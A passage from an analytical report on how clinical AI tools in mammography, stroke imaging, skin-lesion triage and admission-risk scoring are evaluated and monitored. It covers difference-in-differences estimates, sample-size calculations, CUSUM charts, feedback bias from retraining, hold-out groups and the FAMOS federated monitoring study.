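The share fell because screening found more cancers, while the number that appeared between screens stayed the same. That stable number is reassuring, since about two-thirds of the mammograms were now read by only one radiologist, but it is not evidence that the AI prevented interval cancers. The University of Copenhagen's *AI successfully helps detecting more breast cancers around Danish capital* nevertheless calls the case for AI "unequivocal" after nearly three years of use.

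In May 2022, during the first study, the region raised the AI score below which only one radiologist had to read a mammogram, and the callback rate fell from 2.72% to 2.29%. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, found that callbacks fell with AI in Denmark, rose slightly in a Spanish programme and barely changed in several others. It attributes the variation to the choice of cut-off and to how radiologists settle disagreements. The Danish result therefore reflects one way of using version 1.7.0 of the software, and the region has since moved to version 2.1.0.

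Norway has tested AI on a larger scale, but on old images. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* used mammograms from the national programme, BreastScreen Norway, whose records show which women developed cancer. If the programme had treated the 70% of mammograms with the lowest AI scores as clear, it would have missed 1.8% of the cancers that radiologists found. The study estimates the software's accuracy, but it cannot show how radiologists would use the scores, because none of them saw the scores when they read the images.

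### Stroke imaging in England

Some strokes happen when a clot blocks a large artery in the brain. Doctors can remove the clot through a tube, an operation called thrombectomy, if they spot the blockage in time and get the patient to a hospital that performs it. Brainomix 360 Stroke is AI software that helps doctors find these patients from brain scans. More than 70 NHS hospitals have it, according to Digital Health's *AI tool helps spot deadly clots in stroke patients faster, study shows* (2025).

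England could evaluate the software with data it already had from the Sentinel Stroke National Audit Programme (SSNAP), a registry covering every hospital that admits acute stroke patients in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. *Comparison Between In‐Hospital and Community‐Onset Stroke Treated With Endovascular Thrombectomy* reports that SSNAP captures more than 90% of these admissions and follows patients for up to six months. SSNAP has legal permission to collect this data without asking each patient for consent.

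*Artificial intelligence imaging decision support for acute stroke treatment in England* (Nagaratnam, Neuhaus and colleagues, 2025) used SSNAP to compare 26 hospitals that introduced the software with the rest of the 107 hospitals in England that admit stroke patients. An NHS England AI award funded the work, and NHS England's national clinical director for stroke was a co-author.

| Patients who had a thrombectomy | Before | After | Change |
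|---|---|---|---|
| 26 hospitals with the AI | 376 of 15,969 (2.4%) | 751 of 15,428 (4.9%) | +2.5 points |
| Other hospitals | 1,431 of 88,712 (1.6%) | 2,410 of 89,900 (2.7%) | +1.1 points |

These percentages come from the published counts. The paper itself gives slightly lower rates for the later period, 4.6% and 2.6%.

### Comparing changes instead of levels

Both simple comparisons in the table are misleading as estimates of the AI's effect. Comparing the 26 hospitals with their own past gives about 390 extra thrombectomies, but the operation was becoming more common everywhere, so many of those patients would have had it anyway. Comparing the two groups in the later period gives about 340 extra, but the 26 hospitals already had a higher rate before they got the software. Hospitals that adopt a new tool early may have keener staff or better equipment, and their patients may do better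 with or without it.

A difference-in-differences design deals with both problems by subtracting one change from the other:

effect = (change in hospitals with AI) − (change in other hospitals) = 2.5 − 1.1 = 1.4 points

Comparing each group with its own past removes any lasting difference between the groups, and comparing the two changes removes anything that raised the rate equally in both. The remaining 1.4 points amount to about 220 extra thrombectomies.

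The method assumes that, without the AI, the rate would have changed by the same amount in both groups. This can't be observed, and "the same amount" could mean the same number of percentage points or the same relative change. The rate in the other hospitals rose by 1.1 percentage points, which was a 66% increase. If the rate in the 26 hospitals would also have risen by 66% without the AI, the software accounts for only about 150 extra thrombectomies. Nagaratnam and colleagues compared relative changes, and found that the odds of a thrombectomy rose 1.24 times as much in the hospitals with AI (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 1.43).

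That interval is probably too narrow, because it is about as wide as one calculated from the counts alone, which would treat every patient as independent. Patients in the same hospital share doctors, scanners and ambulance routes, so 31,000 patients from 26 hospitals provide less information than 31,000 unrelated patients would.

Something else may also have changed in the 26 hospitals at the same time. If several of them had begun to offer thrombectomy at night in the year the software arrived, their thrombectomy rate would have risen faster than elsewhere, and the AI would have appeared to be the cause. Other hospitals could have bought similar software on their own, which would have made the AI look less useful than it was.

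Researchers can partly test the assumption. The study's SSNAP data go back to January 2019, so researchers can check whether the two groups followed parallel trends before hospitals started using the AI. They can also run the same calculation on a part of stroke care that the software should not affect, such as how soon nurses test whether a patient can swallow. If that also improved faster in the 26 hospitals, better management would be a more likely explanation than AI.

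Nagaratnam and colleagues knew which patients' scans the AI had analysed in the 26 hospitals, but for the other hospitals they knew only how many patients had a thrombectomy. Within the 26 hospitals, the odds of a thrombectomy were 1.57 times as high for patients whose scans the AI had analysed as for other patients. This comparison is more detailed but not necessarily fairer, because doctors may have been more likely to use the software when they already suspected a large clot.

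More thrombectomies should be good for patients, but the thrombectomy rate is a poor measure of harm. If the AI misses a clot and the doctors trust it, the patient does not get a thrombectomy and looks the same in the data as the great majority of stroke patients, who did not need one. A hospital's rate could double while the software regularly missed one kind of blockage.

A Swedish study of the same software has a worse version of this problem. *Implementation of an AI-supported decision-making tool in a high-volume stroke system* used register data on 970 thrombectomy patients at Sahlgrenska University Hospital in Gothenburg. The median time from the first scan to the start of the operation fell from 47 minutes to 36 while staff were learning to use the software, and then to 35. The study included only patients who had a thrombectomy, so it missed those whose clots went unnoticed. It also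 had no comparison hospitals.

### The skin-lesion tool DERM

DERM analyses magnified smartphone photographs of moles and other skin lesions. English hospitals use it for patients GPs have urgently referred for possible skin cancer. If DERM classifies every lesion as harmless, the patient can leave the urgent pathway. Otherwise a hospital dermatologist reviews the case.

*Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) covers 14,500 cases at hospitals in Birmingham and West Suffolk that used DERM, an AI tool that assesses skin lesions for cancer. The data came from post-market surveillance by Skin Analytics, which makes DERM and employed some of the researchers. The researchers knew which version of DERM had assessed each lesion. The first version correctly cleared 41% to 49% of harmless lesions, and the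 second cleared 70% to 73%. Both labelled at least 96% of confirmed cancers as cancer.

The study had no comparison group. Thomas and colleagues acknowledged that the hospitals lacked reliable figures from before DERM on biopsies, on most skin cancers and on how many patients dermatologists sent home. The study therefore could not show whether DERM had changed any of these.

Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024) also questioned the accuracy figures, in a commentary of the same title. DERM had assessed only 75% of the cases. Between the first and second versions of the software, the share of patients with a recorded skin cancer fell from 15.9% to 8.0% in Birmingham and from 15.5% to 9.7% in West Suffolk. A software update cannot change how many patients have cancer, so they suspected that many diagnoses were missing from the later data.

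In *Response*, Thomas, Hyde and colleagues (2024) explained that most of the unassessed lesions were outside DERM's approved use, for example because they were too large for the lens or had ulcerated. They rejected the claim that patients awaiting a biopsy had been counted as harmless. But they agreed that missing results could have biased the later accuracy figures and that more missed cancers might emerge. Lesions that DERM rates as dangerous tend to reach a surgeon first, so an early count is likely to favour the software.

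### Negative results that nobody checks

Doctors do not biopsy skin that looks healthy, so waiting longer for biopsy results would not reveal every cancer the AI missed. Suppose 1,000 lesions include 100 cancers, and the AI flags 90 of them. A dermatologist checks the lesions that the AI cleared and catches 4 of the 10 cancers the AI missed. The other 6 patients go home without a biopsy. The hospital knows of only 94 cancers, so the AI's sensitivity appears to be 90 ÷ 94, or 96%, when it is actually 90%.

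At the Birmingham and West Suffolk hospitals, dermatologists working with Skin Analytics checked every patient DERM had cleared. They overruled it in 36% to 49% of cases, depending on the site and version. Doctors found 12 cancers among the patients cleared by the first version and none among those cleared by the second. Thomas and colleagues concluded that the evidence was good enough to justify dropping the second check for low-risk lesions.

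Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*, thought this was premature. These NHS clinicians followed the first 1,230 lesions that DERM assessed at their hospital trust in Salford. The human check led to the diagnosis of four cancers in lesions that DERM had classified as benign. Three were basal cell carcinomas, which rarely spread. Another three cancers, including an invasive melanoma, were among lesions that DERM had classified as probably precancerous. Those patients still saw a dermatologist, but a hospital that gave such lesions low priority could have delayed the diagnosis.

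DERM's sensitivity in Salford was 95%, compared with 89% for the dermatologists who saw the patients in person. The comparison is unfair to the dermatologists because it covers only lesions they had found suspicious enough to remove or biopsy, and it counts a cancer as missed if they did not list cancer as the first diagnosis on the request form. Restricting the count to biopsied lesions also excluded most of the obviously harmless ones, which helps to explain why DERM correctly cleared only 21% of harmless lesions in Salford.

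The Department of Health and Social Care funded a separate evaluation by Unity Insights and the University of Surrey, which covered 9,649 patients at four NHS sites. NIHR ARC KSS's *Evaluation of Deep Ensemble for the Recognition of Malignancy (DERM)* summarises the results. Dermatologists overruled DERM's recommendation to discharge 754 patients, seven of whom had cancer. No patient the dermatologists discharged is known to have returned with a missed cancer within six months. This is somewhat reassuring, but a slow-growing cancer can take longer to cause concern, and a patient may go to another hospital. Matching discharged patients against the national cancer registry for several years would be a stronger check.

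Detailed comparison data were not available for this evaluation either. Staff described a "transformational" effect on capacity, but DERM was introduced as part of a service in which dermatologists review photographs remotely, so nobody could say how much of the benefit came from the AI and how much from the photographs.

Walton, Llewellyn and colleagues (2026) pooled the available studies for NICE, with public research funding, in *Artificial Intelligence technologies for assessing skin lesions*. They estimated that if DERM worked alone, about half of patients would go home without seeing a dermatologist, and about 8 in every 1,000 patients would go home with an undetected cancer, usually a basal cell carcinoma. Dermatologists miss cancers too, so this figure is hard to interpret without the equivalent figure for the usual service.

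NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) therefore allows the NHS to use DERM for three years on condition that the company collects such comparisons. A health professional must also review the results of patients with black or brown skin, for whom there is little evidence. Hospitals have a small financial incentive to send the company their biopsy results. Walton and colleagues report that a hospital pays £2.30 less per referral if it sends more than half of them.

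### The quality of NHS evaluations

Jennifer Dixon runs the Health Foundation, a charity, and sits on the national commission advising on how to regulate AI in health care. Dixon (2026) argues in *How to seize the growing opportunities of AI and technology ahead* that formal research in the NHS is generally done well, if not always quickly or cheaply, but that local evaluations of new services are "of very mixed quality". Because many are weak, she writes, "there are often strong incentives to overclaim the results". She wants the NHS to standardise these evaluations so that they are fast and cheap but still convince clinicians and patients.

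Dixon draws on her own experience and does not cite a count of good and bad evaluations. The DERM studies fit her description fairly well. A team that included the manufacturer's staff used data with no comparison group and some results still missing to recommend removing a safety check. The stroke evaluation is much stronger, though its early publicity made the AI look better than the final paper did. NeuroNews' *Brainomix announces increased thrombectomy rates at UK centres using its AI software* reported that thrombectomy rates had risen by 115% in hospitals with the AI and 65% in the others, while the published increases were 100% and 62.5%.

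Dixon also sees an advantage in a single national health system, because it can coordinate data and standards. The stroke study supports her view. SSNAP had been collecting the same information from every hospital for years, so researchers had figures from before the AI was introduced and from hospitals that did not take part. The DERM sites had neither kind of data, although they belong to the same NHS. The pelvic mesh affair involved a similar gap.

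### Whether a registry has found an unknown fault

In none of these studies did a national registry reveal a fault in a working AI tool that nobody already knew about. The problems that did come to light were found in other ways:

| Problem | How people found it |
|---|---|
| Danish AI gave low scores to 14 women with cancer | A radiologist still read every mammogram |
| DERM called four cancers in Salford benign | Dermatologists checked the cases it had cleared |
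| Staff photographed some lesions for DERM with an unapproved lens | The company audited its images |
| Google's mammography AI flagged too many women in London | Kelly and colleagues watched its output during a test that did not affect care |

In the Danish cases, detecting cancer in women with low scores depended on the radiologists. Vejborg reports that they called back 215 of these 53,438 women and found the 14 cancers among them. All were new lesions or had changed since the previous mammogram. The radiologists had access to the earlier images, which the AI could not see.

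The tools may have had other faults that no one found through the registries. Most of these researchers set out to measure speed, workload or accuracy, and a fault that affected a small group of patients could easily be missed in the averages. Researchers could use SSNAP to search for such faults more directly. Among patients whose scans the software had cleared, they could look for those whom doctors later found to have a blocked artery, or who were unexpectedly disabled six months on. They would first need the software's result for each patient from every hospital that uses it.

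## Statistical limits on detecting harm and drift

Even if a health service stored every AI result and linked it to the patient's later diagnoses, it would need many patients, and often years, to distinguish harm caused by a tool from chance. The number of patients depends mainly on how rare the outcome is and how much the tool changes its frequency. Breast screening is a good example because interval cancers are rare, serious and slow to appear.

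### How many women a comparison needs

Suppose that 2.0 of every 1,000 women develop an interval cancer when two radiologists read their mammograms, and that the rate rises to 2.5 when AI replaces one of the radiologists. Analysts compare the two groups and accept a 5% chance of announcing a difference that does not exist. If the rise is real, they want an 80% chance of detecting it, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of women they need in each group is:

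n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.0020 and p₂ is 0.0025. The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. The term in square brackets measures how much the two rates vary by chance. The result is about 141,000 women in each group, with roughly 282 interval cancers expected in the group screened without AI and 352 in the group screened with it.

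A local screening service might see 25,000 women a year and a national programme two million, which is about the size of England's. If AI reads half of the mammograms in each case, the time needed to screen enough women is:

| Interval cancers per 1,000, without and with AI | Women needed in each group | Local service | National programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 and 4.0 | 11,700 | 11 months | 4 days |
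| 2.0 and 2.5 | 141,000 | 11 years | 7 weeks |
| 2.0 and 2.25 | 532,000 | 43 years | 6 months |

Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of women needed, because the sample-size formula divides by the square of that difference. The local service could detect a doubling of interval cancers, but it would have replaced the software several times before it could detect a 25% rise.

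Both services then have to wait for the cancers to appear. English women return for screening after three years, so the national comparison would take about three years and two months, plus the time the cancer registry needs to complete its records. If AI kept reading half the mammograms, it would read more than three million in that time. Nearly 1,600 of the women screened this way would get an interval cancer that they would not have had with two radiologists.

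A large programme can shorten the wait by counting only the interval cancers that appear in the first year. If these are a quarter of all interval cancers, the rates to compare are 0.5 and 0.625 per 1,000, and the analysts need about 564,000 women in each group. The national programme would screen that many in seven months and have its answer after 19 months instead of 38. This assumes that AI increases early and late interval cancers by the same proportion. If AI mostly missed slow-growing tumours, the first-year count could look normal.

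Dividing the EDITH trial's 660,000 women equally among three ways of reading would put 220,000 in each group. That is enough by this formula, but the true requirement is higher because women who attend on the same clinic day share staff and machines.

With a million women in each group, chance would seldom move the difference by more than 0.13 per 1,000. Bias then becomes a greater danger than chance. If the clinics that chose AI served slightly older women, age alone might produce a difference of that size. Adding more women would make the biased estimate look more certain without correcting it.

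### When the records show the wrong exposure

The calculation also assumes that analysts know which mammograms the AI read. A service might record the date it installed the software and mark every later mammogram as AI-read, although the software was sometimes offline. Suppose that 30% of the women marked as exposed actually had two human readers. The interval cancer rate in the marked group would be:

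0.7 × 2.5 + 0.3 × 2.0 = 2.35 per 1,000

The observed difference from the unexposed group shrinks from 0.5 to 0.35, or 70% of its true size. The number of women needed in each group roughly doubles, to 278,000. If AI had also read 30% of the mammograms marked as human-read, the difference would fall to 0.2 and each group would need about 880,000 women.

The national programme could screen even 880,000 women per group in less than a year, but analysts would still get the size of the harm wrong. With the first kind of error alone, they would estimate that AI raised interval cancers by 17.5% when the true increase was 25%. The English stroke study has a similar problem because hospitals with the software did not use it on every patient. Its comparison between hospitals can measure the effect of buying the tool but probably understates the effect of using it.

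These examples assume that the recording errors are random. Staff may be more likely to forget to log the AI on busy days, when radiologists also miss more cancers. The missed cancers would then count against the human readers and make the AI look safer than it is.

### The cumulative sum chart

A comparison of two large groups gives one answer at the end, whereas a hospital needs to know as soon as possible that something has changed. Vaccine researchers use sequential tests for this purpose. A related method, the risk-adjusted cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, is common in surgery. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, explain how it works. For each patient, the analyst needs the expected probability p of a bad outcome and the actual outcome y, which is 1 if the bad outcome happened and 0 if it did not. The patient's score is:

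score = y·log R − log(1 − p + Rp)

R is the size of the change in the odds that the analyst most wants to detect, so R = 2 means a doubling. The analyst adds each score to a running total, resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative, and investigates when the total passes a set limit.

For software that sorts head scans by urgency, the bad outcome could be a late report on an urgent scan. The hospital's earlier records give the expected probability of a late report, which is higher at busy times.

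| Scan | Expected chance of a late report | Late? | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | No | −0.10 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | Yes | +0.60 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.3 | Yes | +0.43 | 1.03 |
| 4 | 0.1 | No | −0.10 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.2 | Yes | +0.51 | 1.44 |

The late report on scan 3 adds less than the one on scan 2 because delays were more likely at that hour. The reset to zero after scan 1 keeps a long run of good results from offsetting later bad ones and hiding a problem. Steiner and Woodall compared CUSUM with an older chart that lacks this reset. In one simulation, surgeons lost the expected 10% of their patients except for a run of six deaths just before the hundredth patient. At the hundredth patient, every CUSUM was over its limit, compared with 32% of the older charts.

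A high limit means fewer false alarms but slower detection. For surgery with an expected death rate of 5% and R = 2, a limit of 2.9 gives one false alarm in about 1,300 patients on average. Small changes can take a long time to detect. When the simulated death rate rose from 10% to 12.5%, only 12% of the CUSUM charts were over their limit 100 patients later. Setting R to match the smaller rise would have raised this share only to 15%.

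To detect the rise in interval cancers from 2.0 to 2.5 per 1,000, an analyst could set R to 1.25 and the limit to 4. By a standard approximation, the chart would pass its limit after roughly 55,000 women's results, with about one false alarm per million women. The chart needs fewer women than the two-group comparison because it treats the expected rate of 2.0 as known. If that rate is out of date, perhaps because interval cancers are rising everywhere, the total will climb even though the AI is harmless.

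Many hospitals see too few patients for any control chart to help. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* applied CUSUM charts to quality measures in Bavarian hospitals that averaged about 50 cases a year. One measure had a failure rate of 1.07%, so an average hospital would expect about one failure every two years. If the rate doubled, the hospital would expect about one a year, and it would take a long time to distinguish that increase from chance.

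A chart that crosses its limit also does not identify the cause. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, which used routine British maternity data, recommends checking the accuracy of the data before investigating anything else. With AI, the next step might be to check whether the software, the scanner or the staff had changed.

### False alarms across many charts

Imperial College London has run CUSUM charts on a national scale since 2007. Every month it analyses hospital deaths at around 135 English NHS trusts, with a separate chart at each trust for each of 122 diagnoses and procedures, or almost 16,500 charts in total. If each chart had a 5% chance of a false alarm in a year, trusts would face more than 800 false alarms over that year.

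Imperial sets the limits so that each chart has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, which still allows up to 17 false alarms a year across all charts. In *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, Cecil, Bottle and colleagues (2018) estimated that chance could account for 49 (19%) of the 255 alerts generated between January 2011 and November 2013.

A national system that tracked 20 AI tools on five outcomes in ten patient groups would need 1,000 charts, and more if it separated the results by hospital or software version. If each chart had a 5% chance of a false alarm each year, there would be about 50 false alarms a year even if every tool were safe. At 0.1%, there would be about one.

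The stricter standard delays the detection of real harm. In the breast screening example, 1.96 becomes 3.29 in the formula, and the number of women needed in each arm rises from 141,000 to about 306,000. Detecting harm in a subgroup takes even longer. If an ethnic group makes up 5% of the women screened, the national programme needs almost three years, instead of seven weeks, to screen 141,000 women from that group in each arm, even at the ordinary 5% standard. A reasonable compromise would be to apply the ordinary standard to a few serious harms chosen in advance and the stricter one to everything else.

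Each alert also creates work. In *National hospital mortality surveillance system*, Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues (2018) examined 154 alerts that the Care Quality Commission, England's health regulator, had asked trusts to investigate. Trusts usually reviewed the notes of about 24 patients per alert. They found care they could improve in 69% of cases and coding problems in half, and in 25% they thought failings might have affected patients' outcomes. The researchers also found that a typical alert letter reached the trust 15 weeks after deaths had passed the limit.

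These figures suggest that many alerts were useful, but there was no comparison with trusts that had received none. A careful review of 24 patients' notes would probably find something to improve in most hospitals. Stronger evidence comes from an early alert that helped prompt the investigation of Stafford Hospital, where inspectors found severe failings in emergency care. This shows that routine national data can help expose a serious problem, at least when many patients are dying.

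It is harder to tell whether acting on an alert helps. In the study by Cecil, Bottle and colleagues, the risk of death relative to the expected level fell by 61% in the nine months after an alert. Much of the fall came almost immediately, before most trusts could have investigated. Some of it was probably regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually bad period to be followed by a more ordinary one. A hospital that switched off an AI tool after a run of bad results would probably also see an improvement, even if the tool hadn't caused them.

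### When a warning changes the outcome

All of these methods compare what happened with what analysts expected. When a tool predicts illness, doctors may act on the prediction and prevent the illness, which can make a useful tool look inaccurate.

Scotland has used such a tool, SPARRA (Scottish Patients at Risk of Readmission and Admission), since 2006. It estimates each person's chance of an emergency hospital admission in the next 12 months. Public Health Scotland calculates the scores every month from linked national records of hospital stays, prescriptions and long-term conditions. The scores cover about 80% of residents, according to the Vallejos Group's *Predicting emergency admissions in Scotland*. GPs can look up a patient's score and decide whether to offer closer follow-up or change medicines.

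Suppose that 1,000 patients each have a predicted admission risk of 40%, and that 400 of them would be admitted under usual care. Their GPs act on the predictions and prevent 100 of those admissions, so the records show 300. An analyst would see the same numbers if the GPs had done nothing and the true risk had been 30%.

Retraining the model on these records could undo this success. The new version would give similar patients a score of 30%. If GPs offered extra care only to patients scoring above 35%, these patients would no longer get it and 400 of them would be admitted. The next retraining would restore the score to 40%, so GPs would resume the extra care and the cycle would repeat.

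Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, analysed this cycle mathematically. The original score estimates the risk under usual care, but its replacement estimates the risk after doctors have acted on the original. In a simplified form, for patients with the same characteristics:

next score = h(current score)

The function h gives the share of patients who have the bad outcome when doctors act on the current score. It slopes downwards because a higher score leads to more treatment and so to fewer bad outcomes. The next score equals the current one at a single balance point. If h is steeper than −1 there, so that an extra point on the score prevents more than a point of risk, successive versions of the score swing between two values. If the slope is gentler, they can settle.

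A risk score that settles at a stable value is not necessarily good for patients. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating*, give the example of a patient whose risk of heart disease or stroke is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. A score that had settled at 30% would lead to milder treatment than the patient needed, and the patient's risk would stay at 30%, so the score would look perfectly accurate.

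Feedback can also make a better model look worse. In a simulation by Liley and colleagues, when nobody acted on the predictions, a crude old model was wrong by an average of 12.4 percentage points and its replacement by 5.6. When people acted on the old model's scores and the replacement was trained on the resulting data, the replacement's average error rose to 19.7 points. A manager who saw only the 12.4 and the 19.7 would keep the old model.

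The problem arose in practice when researchers built SPARRA's fourth version. They trained it on the records of about 4.8 million people from 2013 to 2018, while GPs were already using version 3. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024) showed that the new version was better at finding high-risk patients. The 50,000 people it ranked highest included about 4,000 more who went on to have an emergency admission or die than version 3's top 50,000 did. But if GPs had successfully helped patients with a particular risk factor, version 4 would underestimate the danger of that factor. Nobody knows how large this error is, because Scotland has no recent records from a time when GPs had no scores.

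A trial in Wales suggests the error need not be in the expected direction. *Effects and costs of implementing predictive risk stratification in primary care* (Snooks, Bailey-Jones and colleagues, 2018) reports on a similar score, PRISM, which 32 general practices received in random order. Linked records on 230,099 people showed that emergency admissions rose by about 1% when practices had the score, and NHS costs rose by £76 per person. Perhaps GPs who looked more closely at their patients found more who needed hospital. If so, retraining would exaggerate the risk.

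Accurate predictions evidently do not guarantee better care, although the result is less clear for the patients PRISM was mainly meant to help. In the 0.5% at highest risk, average admissions fell from 3.48 to 3.30 per person per year, but the adjusted analysis showed a rise. The practices had also volunteered, and their staff logged in to PRISM only about eight times per practice.

Feedback is less of a problem for software that reads scans, because its warnings cannot change whether a patient had a tumour at the time of the scan. These warnings can still affect which patients have a biopsy, and therefore which tumours doctors find.

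### Updating a score without learning from its own effects

One remedy is a hold-out group, a random sample of patients whose doctors do not receive the score. These patients have access to the same treatments as everyone else, and their records show the risk under usual care. Analysts can retrain the score on those records, and can compare the group's outcomes with those of other patients to see whether using the score improves care. Patients who had a score but received no extra treatment are not an adequate substitute, because their doctors may have had good reasons not to give it.

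The ethical objection to hold-out sets is that doctors would be treating some patients without information that could help them. Researchers usually defend random allocation on the grounds that nobody knows which treatment is better. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, point out that this defence is seldom available for hold-out sets, because there is little reason to keep updating a score unless it helps patients.

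Asking for consent would not solve the problem, because the people who agreed would probably differ from those who refused, and a score trained on them could be wrong for everyone else. Withholding the score from whole practices or regions would at least give neighbours the same care, but the care patients received would then depend on where they lived.

Chislett and colleagues conclude that whether a model's output can be withheld from a hold-out group depends on the danger to those patients. They think a hold-out group could be acceptable for SPARRA, which predicts emergency admissions, because an admission may be months away and the score is only a small part of a GP's decision. They reject one for a hospital system that checks patients for signs of sepsis every 15 minutes, because withholding an alert could kill someone.

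Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that having no hold-out group, whose members get no risk score, can be less ethical than having one. Withholding a score harms a limited number of people, while a badly updated score harms everyone who relies on it. They studied pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can make less likely. Women in the hold-out group would not benefit from a score that helps decide who should take aspirin, but too small a group would make the score inaccurate for all later pregnancies.

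Under these assumptions, the total cost of the best compromise grows no faster than N^(2/3) for a population of size N. A population eight times as large would have about four times the total cost, or half as much per person. This is an advantage for a national system, and it arises because the new score's accuracy depends on the number of patients in the hold-out group, not their share of the population.

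Another remedy is to record what doctors do in response to each score and how the patient's condition changes, so that analysts can estimate what the risk would have been without the intervention. Liley, Emerson and colleagues prefer this where it is possible, because it gives analysts the most flexibility. It also means no patient has to go without the score. Chislett and colleagues doubt it is practical in most of the NHS, which lacks the necessary digital systems. A surgeon may also be unable to say how much a risk score influenced the decision to operate. Detailed recording also raises ethical problems because it takes time away from patients and collects more information about them. Errors from incomplete records could affect everyone.

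Doctors could instead follow a fixed rule, such as stopping a particular drug whenever the risk exceeds 50%. Analysts would then know which action each score had led to. But the rule would leave less room for the doctor's judgement and the patient's wishes, and it could bring the software under medical device regulation.

SPARRA's developers proposed a simpler solution, which is to give GPs the higher of the version 3 and version 4 scores. This protects patients whose risk version 4 has learned to understate, but it slightly overstates the risk for others, who may then take up some of the GPs' limited time. It also keeps version 3 in use, with a formula that has not changed since 2012. The Vallejos Group, which helped to develop version 4, now describes version 4 as a replacement for version 3 that Public Health Scotland will introduce soon.

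A staged roll-out like the one in Wales avoids some of these difficulties because the practices still waiting for the score serve as a temporary hold-out group. Once every practice has the score, there is no hold-out group left, and the same difficulties return with the next update.

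## Direct monitoring of AI inputs, outputs and users

On the day of a scan, a screening service can check which images reached its AI software, what the software reported and whether staff agreed, without knowing whether the software was right. The service may wait three years to learn how many cancers the software missed. According to the 2025 review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy*, measuring accuracy requires ground truth, so it suits periodic audits better than real-time monitoring.

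### Whether the tool is running

The simplest check is to count the scans that the software processes. The Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, uses 17 imaging algorithms of its own, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) reports that the weekly count for two of them fell to zero. One, which maps nerve fibres in the brain, stopped because someone had changed the label on a type of scan and the system that sends images to the algorithm no longer recognised it. The other, which outlines the prostate for radiotherapy, stopped after a change to the computer systems. Neither algorithm gave a wrong answer, so a test of accuracy on stored images would have missed both faults. Staff noticed them from a weekly email and from control charts.

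Usage counts can also reveal misunderstandings. When the number of results that radiologists accepted or rejected suddenly rose for one algorithm, the team traced the increase to one new user. The user wanted results from a kidney stone tool but was also clicking on body fat and muscle measurements from another tool.

### The FAMOS study

Many hospitals lack the staff and computer systems to monitor every AI product themselves. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a shared system at two large NHS organisations. Two commercial AI tools analysed old chest X-rays, 898 at the first site and 564 at the second, as if they were new. Each site processed its own images and sent only summary figures to a central dashboard, an arrangement known as federated monitoring. Results appeared about 20 seconds after an image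 entered the system.

| What FAMOS monitored | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Distance of each image from the average | 78 unusual images at site 1 |
| AI findings | Cumulative sum charts for each finding | Four drift signals at site 1 |
| Readers | Share of AI results they accepted, over three months | No trend at site 1, a rise at site 2 |

To find unusual images, a separate AI model converted each X-ray into a long list of numbers describing its appearance. The researchers condensed the list to 27 numbers and calculated a statistic called Hotelling's T²:

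T² = (x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m)

Here x is the image's 27 numbers, m is their average across all images, and S describes how much they normally vary and move together. If each image had only one number, T² would be the square of its distance from the average, measured in standard deviations.

The researchers set the threshold slightly above the level that the most unusual 10% of images exceed, so the method would flag a little under 10% of almost any collection. It flagged 78 images here, or 8.7% of the total, and we can learn little about the hospital's X-rays from that number. The problems in the flagged images are more informative. The researchers found poor positioning in 43, implants or medical devices in 16 and artefacts in 12, with some images in more than one group. They put the share with real quality problems at 90%, but their breakdown covers only 66 images, or 85% of the 78. They also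 do not report how many unflagged images had the same problems, so it is unclear how well the method singles out images with these problems.

The researchers used a baseline set of X-rays to estimate how often each AI tool should report each abnormality in patients of a given age and sex. They then used cumulative sum charts to check whether the odds of each finding had doubled or halved. The first tool reported one kind of lung opacity more often than expected, and two changes in the aorta, the body's main artery, less often. The second reported masses in the middle of the chest more often than expected.

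All four signals could be false alarms. Each chart had about a 5% chance of giving a false alarm, and Luis and colleagues did not correct for the number of charts. Every finding has one chart for increases and one for decreases, so if each of the two tools reported 20 findings, there would be 80 charts. About four of them would signal by chance.

The study also does not show that FAMOS would catch a real fault. Neither manufacturer updated its software during the study, and the researchers did not deliberately introduce a fault, for example by adding images from a scanner known to cause errors in the AI. They also lost the image and output data from the second site, because the platform deleted raw data after 30 days and nobody had extracted them in time. The first and last authors work for Newton's Tree, the company that makes the platform. The study's conclusion that such monitoring is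 feasible is reasonable for installing and running the system, but a trial on live patients would be a much harder test.

### Automation bias

People who work with an automated system may show automation bias, which means they rely on the system too much and stop using their own judgement. Luis and colleagues cite a mammography experiment in which AI suggestions influenced how radiologists read the images. A hospital that expects its radiologists to catch the AI's mistakes therefore needs to know whether they still do.

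FAMOS looked for automation bias by measuring how often readers agreed with the AI. Four readers at each site took part in ten sessions over three months. At each session, they saw 18 X-rays with the AI's results and accepted or rejected each result. Readers had to agree with every finding to accept a result, so a tool that listed more findings gave them more reasons to reject its results.

Agreement did not rise at the first site. At the second, the log-odds of agreement rose by 0.074 per session (p = 0.020), which corresponds to a rise from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the tenth. With 18 X-rays per session, a typical reader would have accepted 13 results in the first session and 15 in the tenth.

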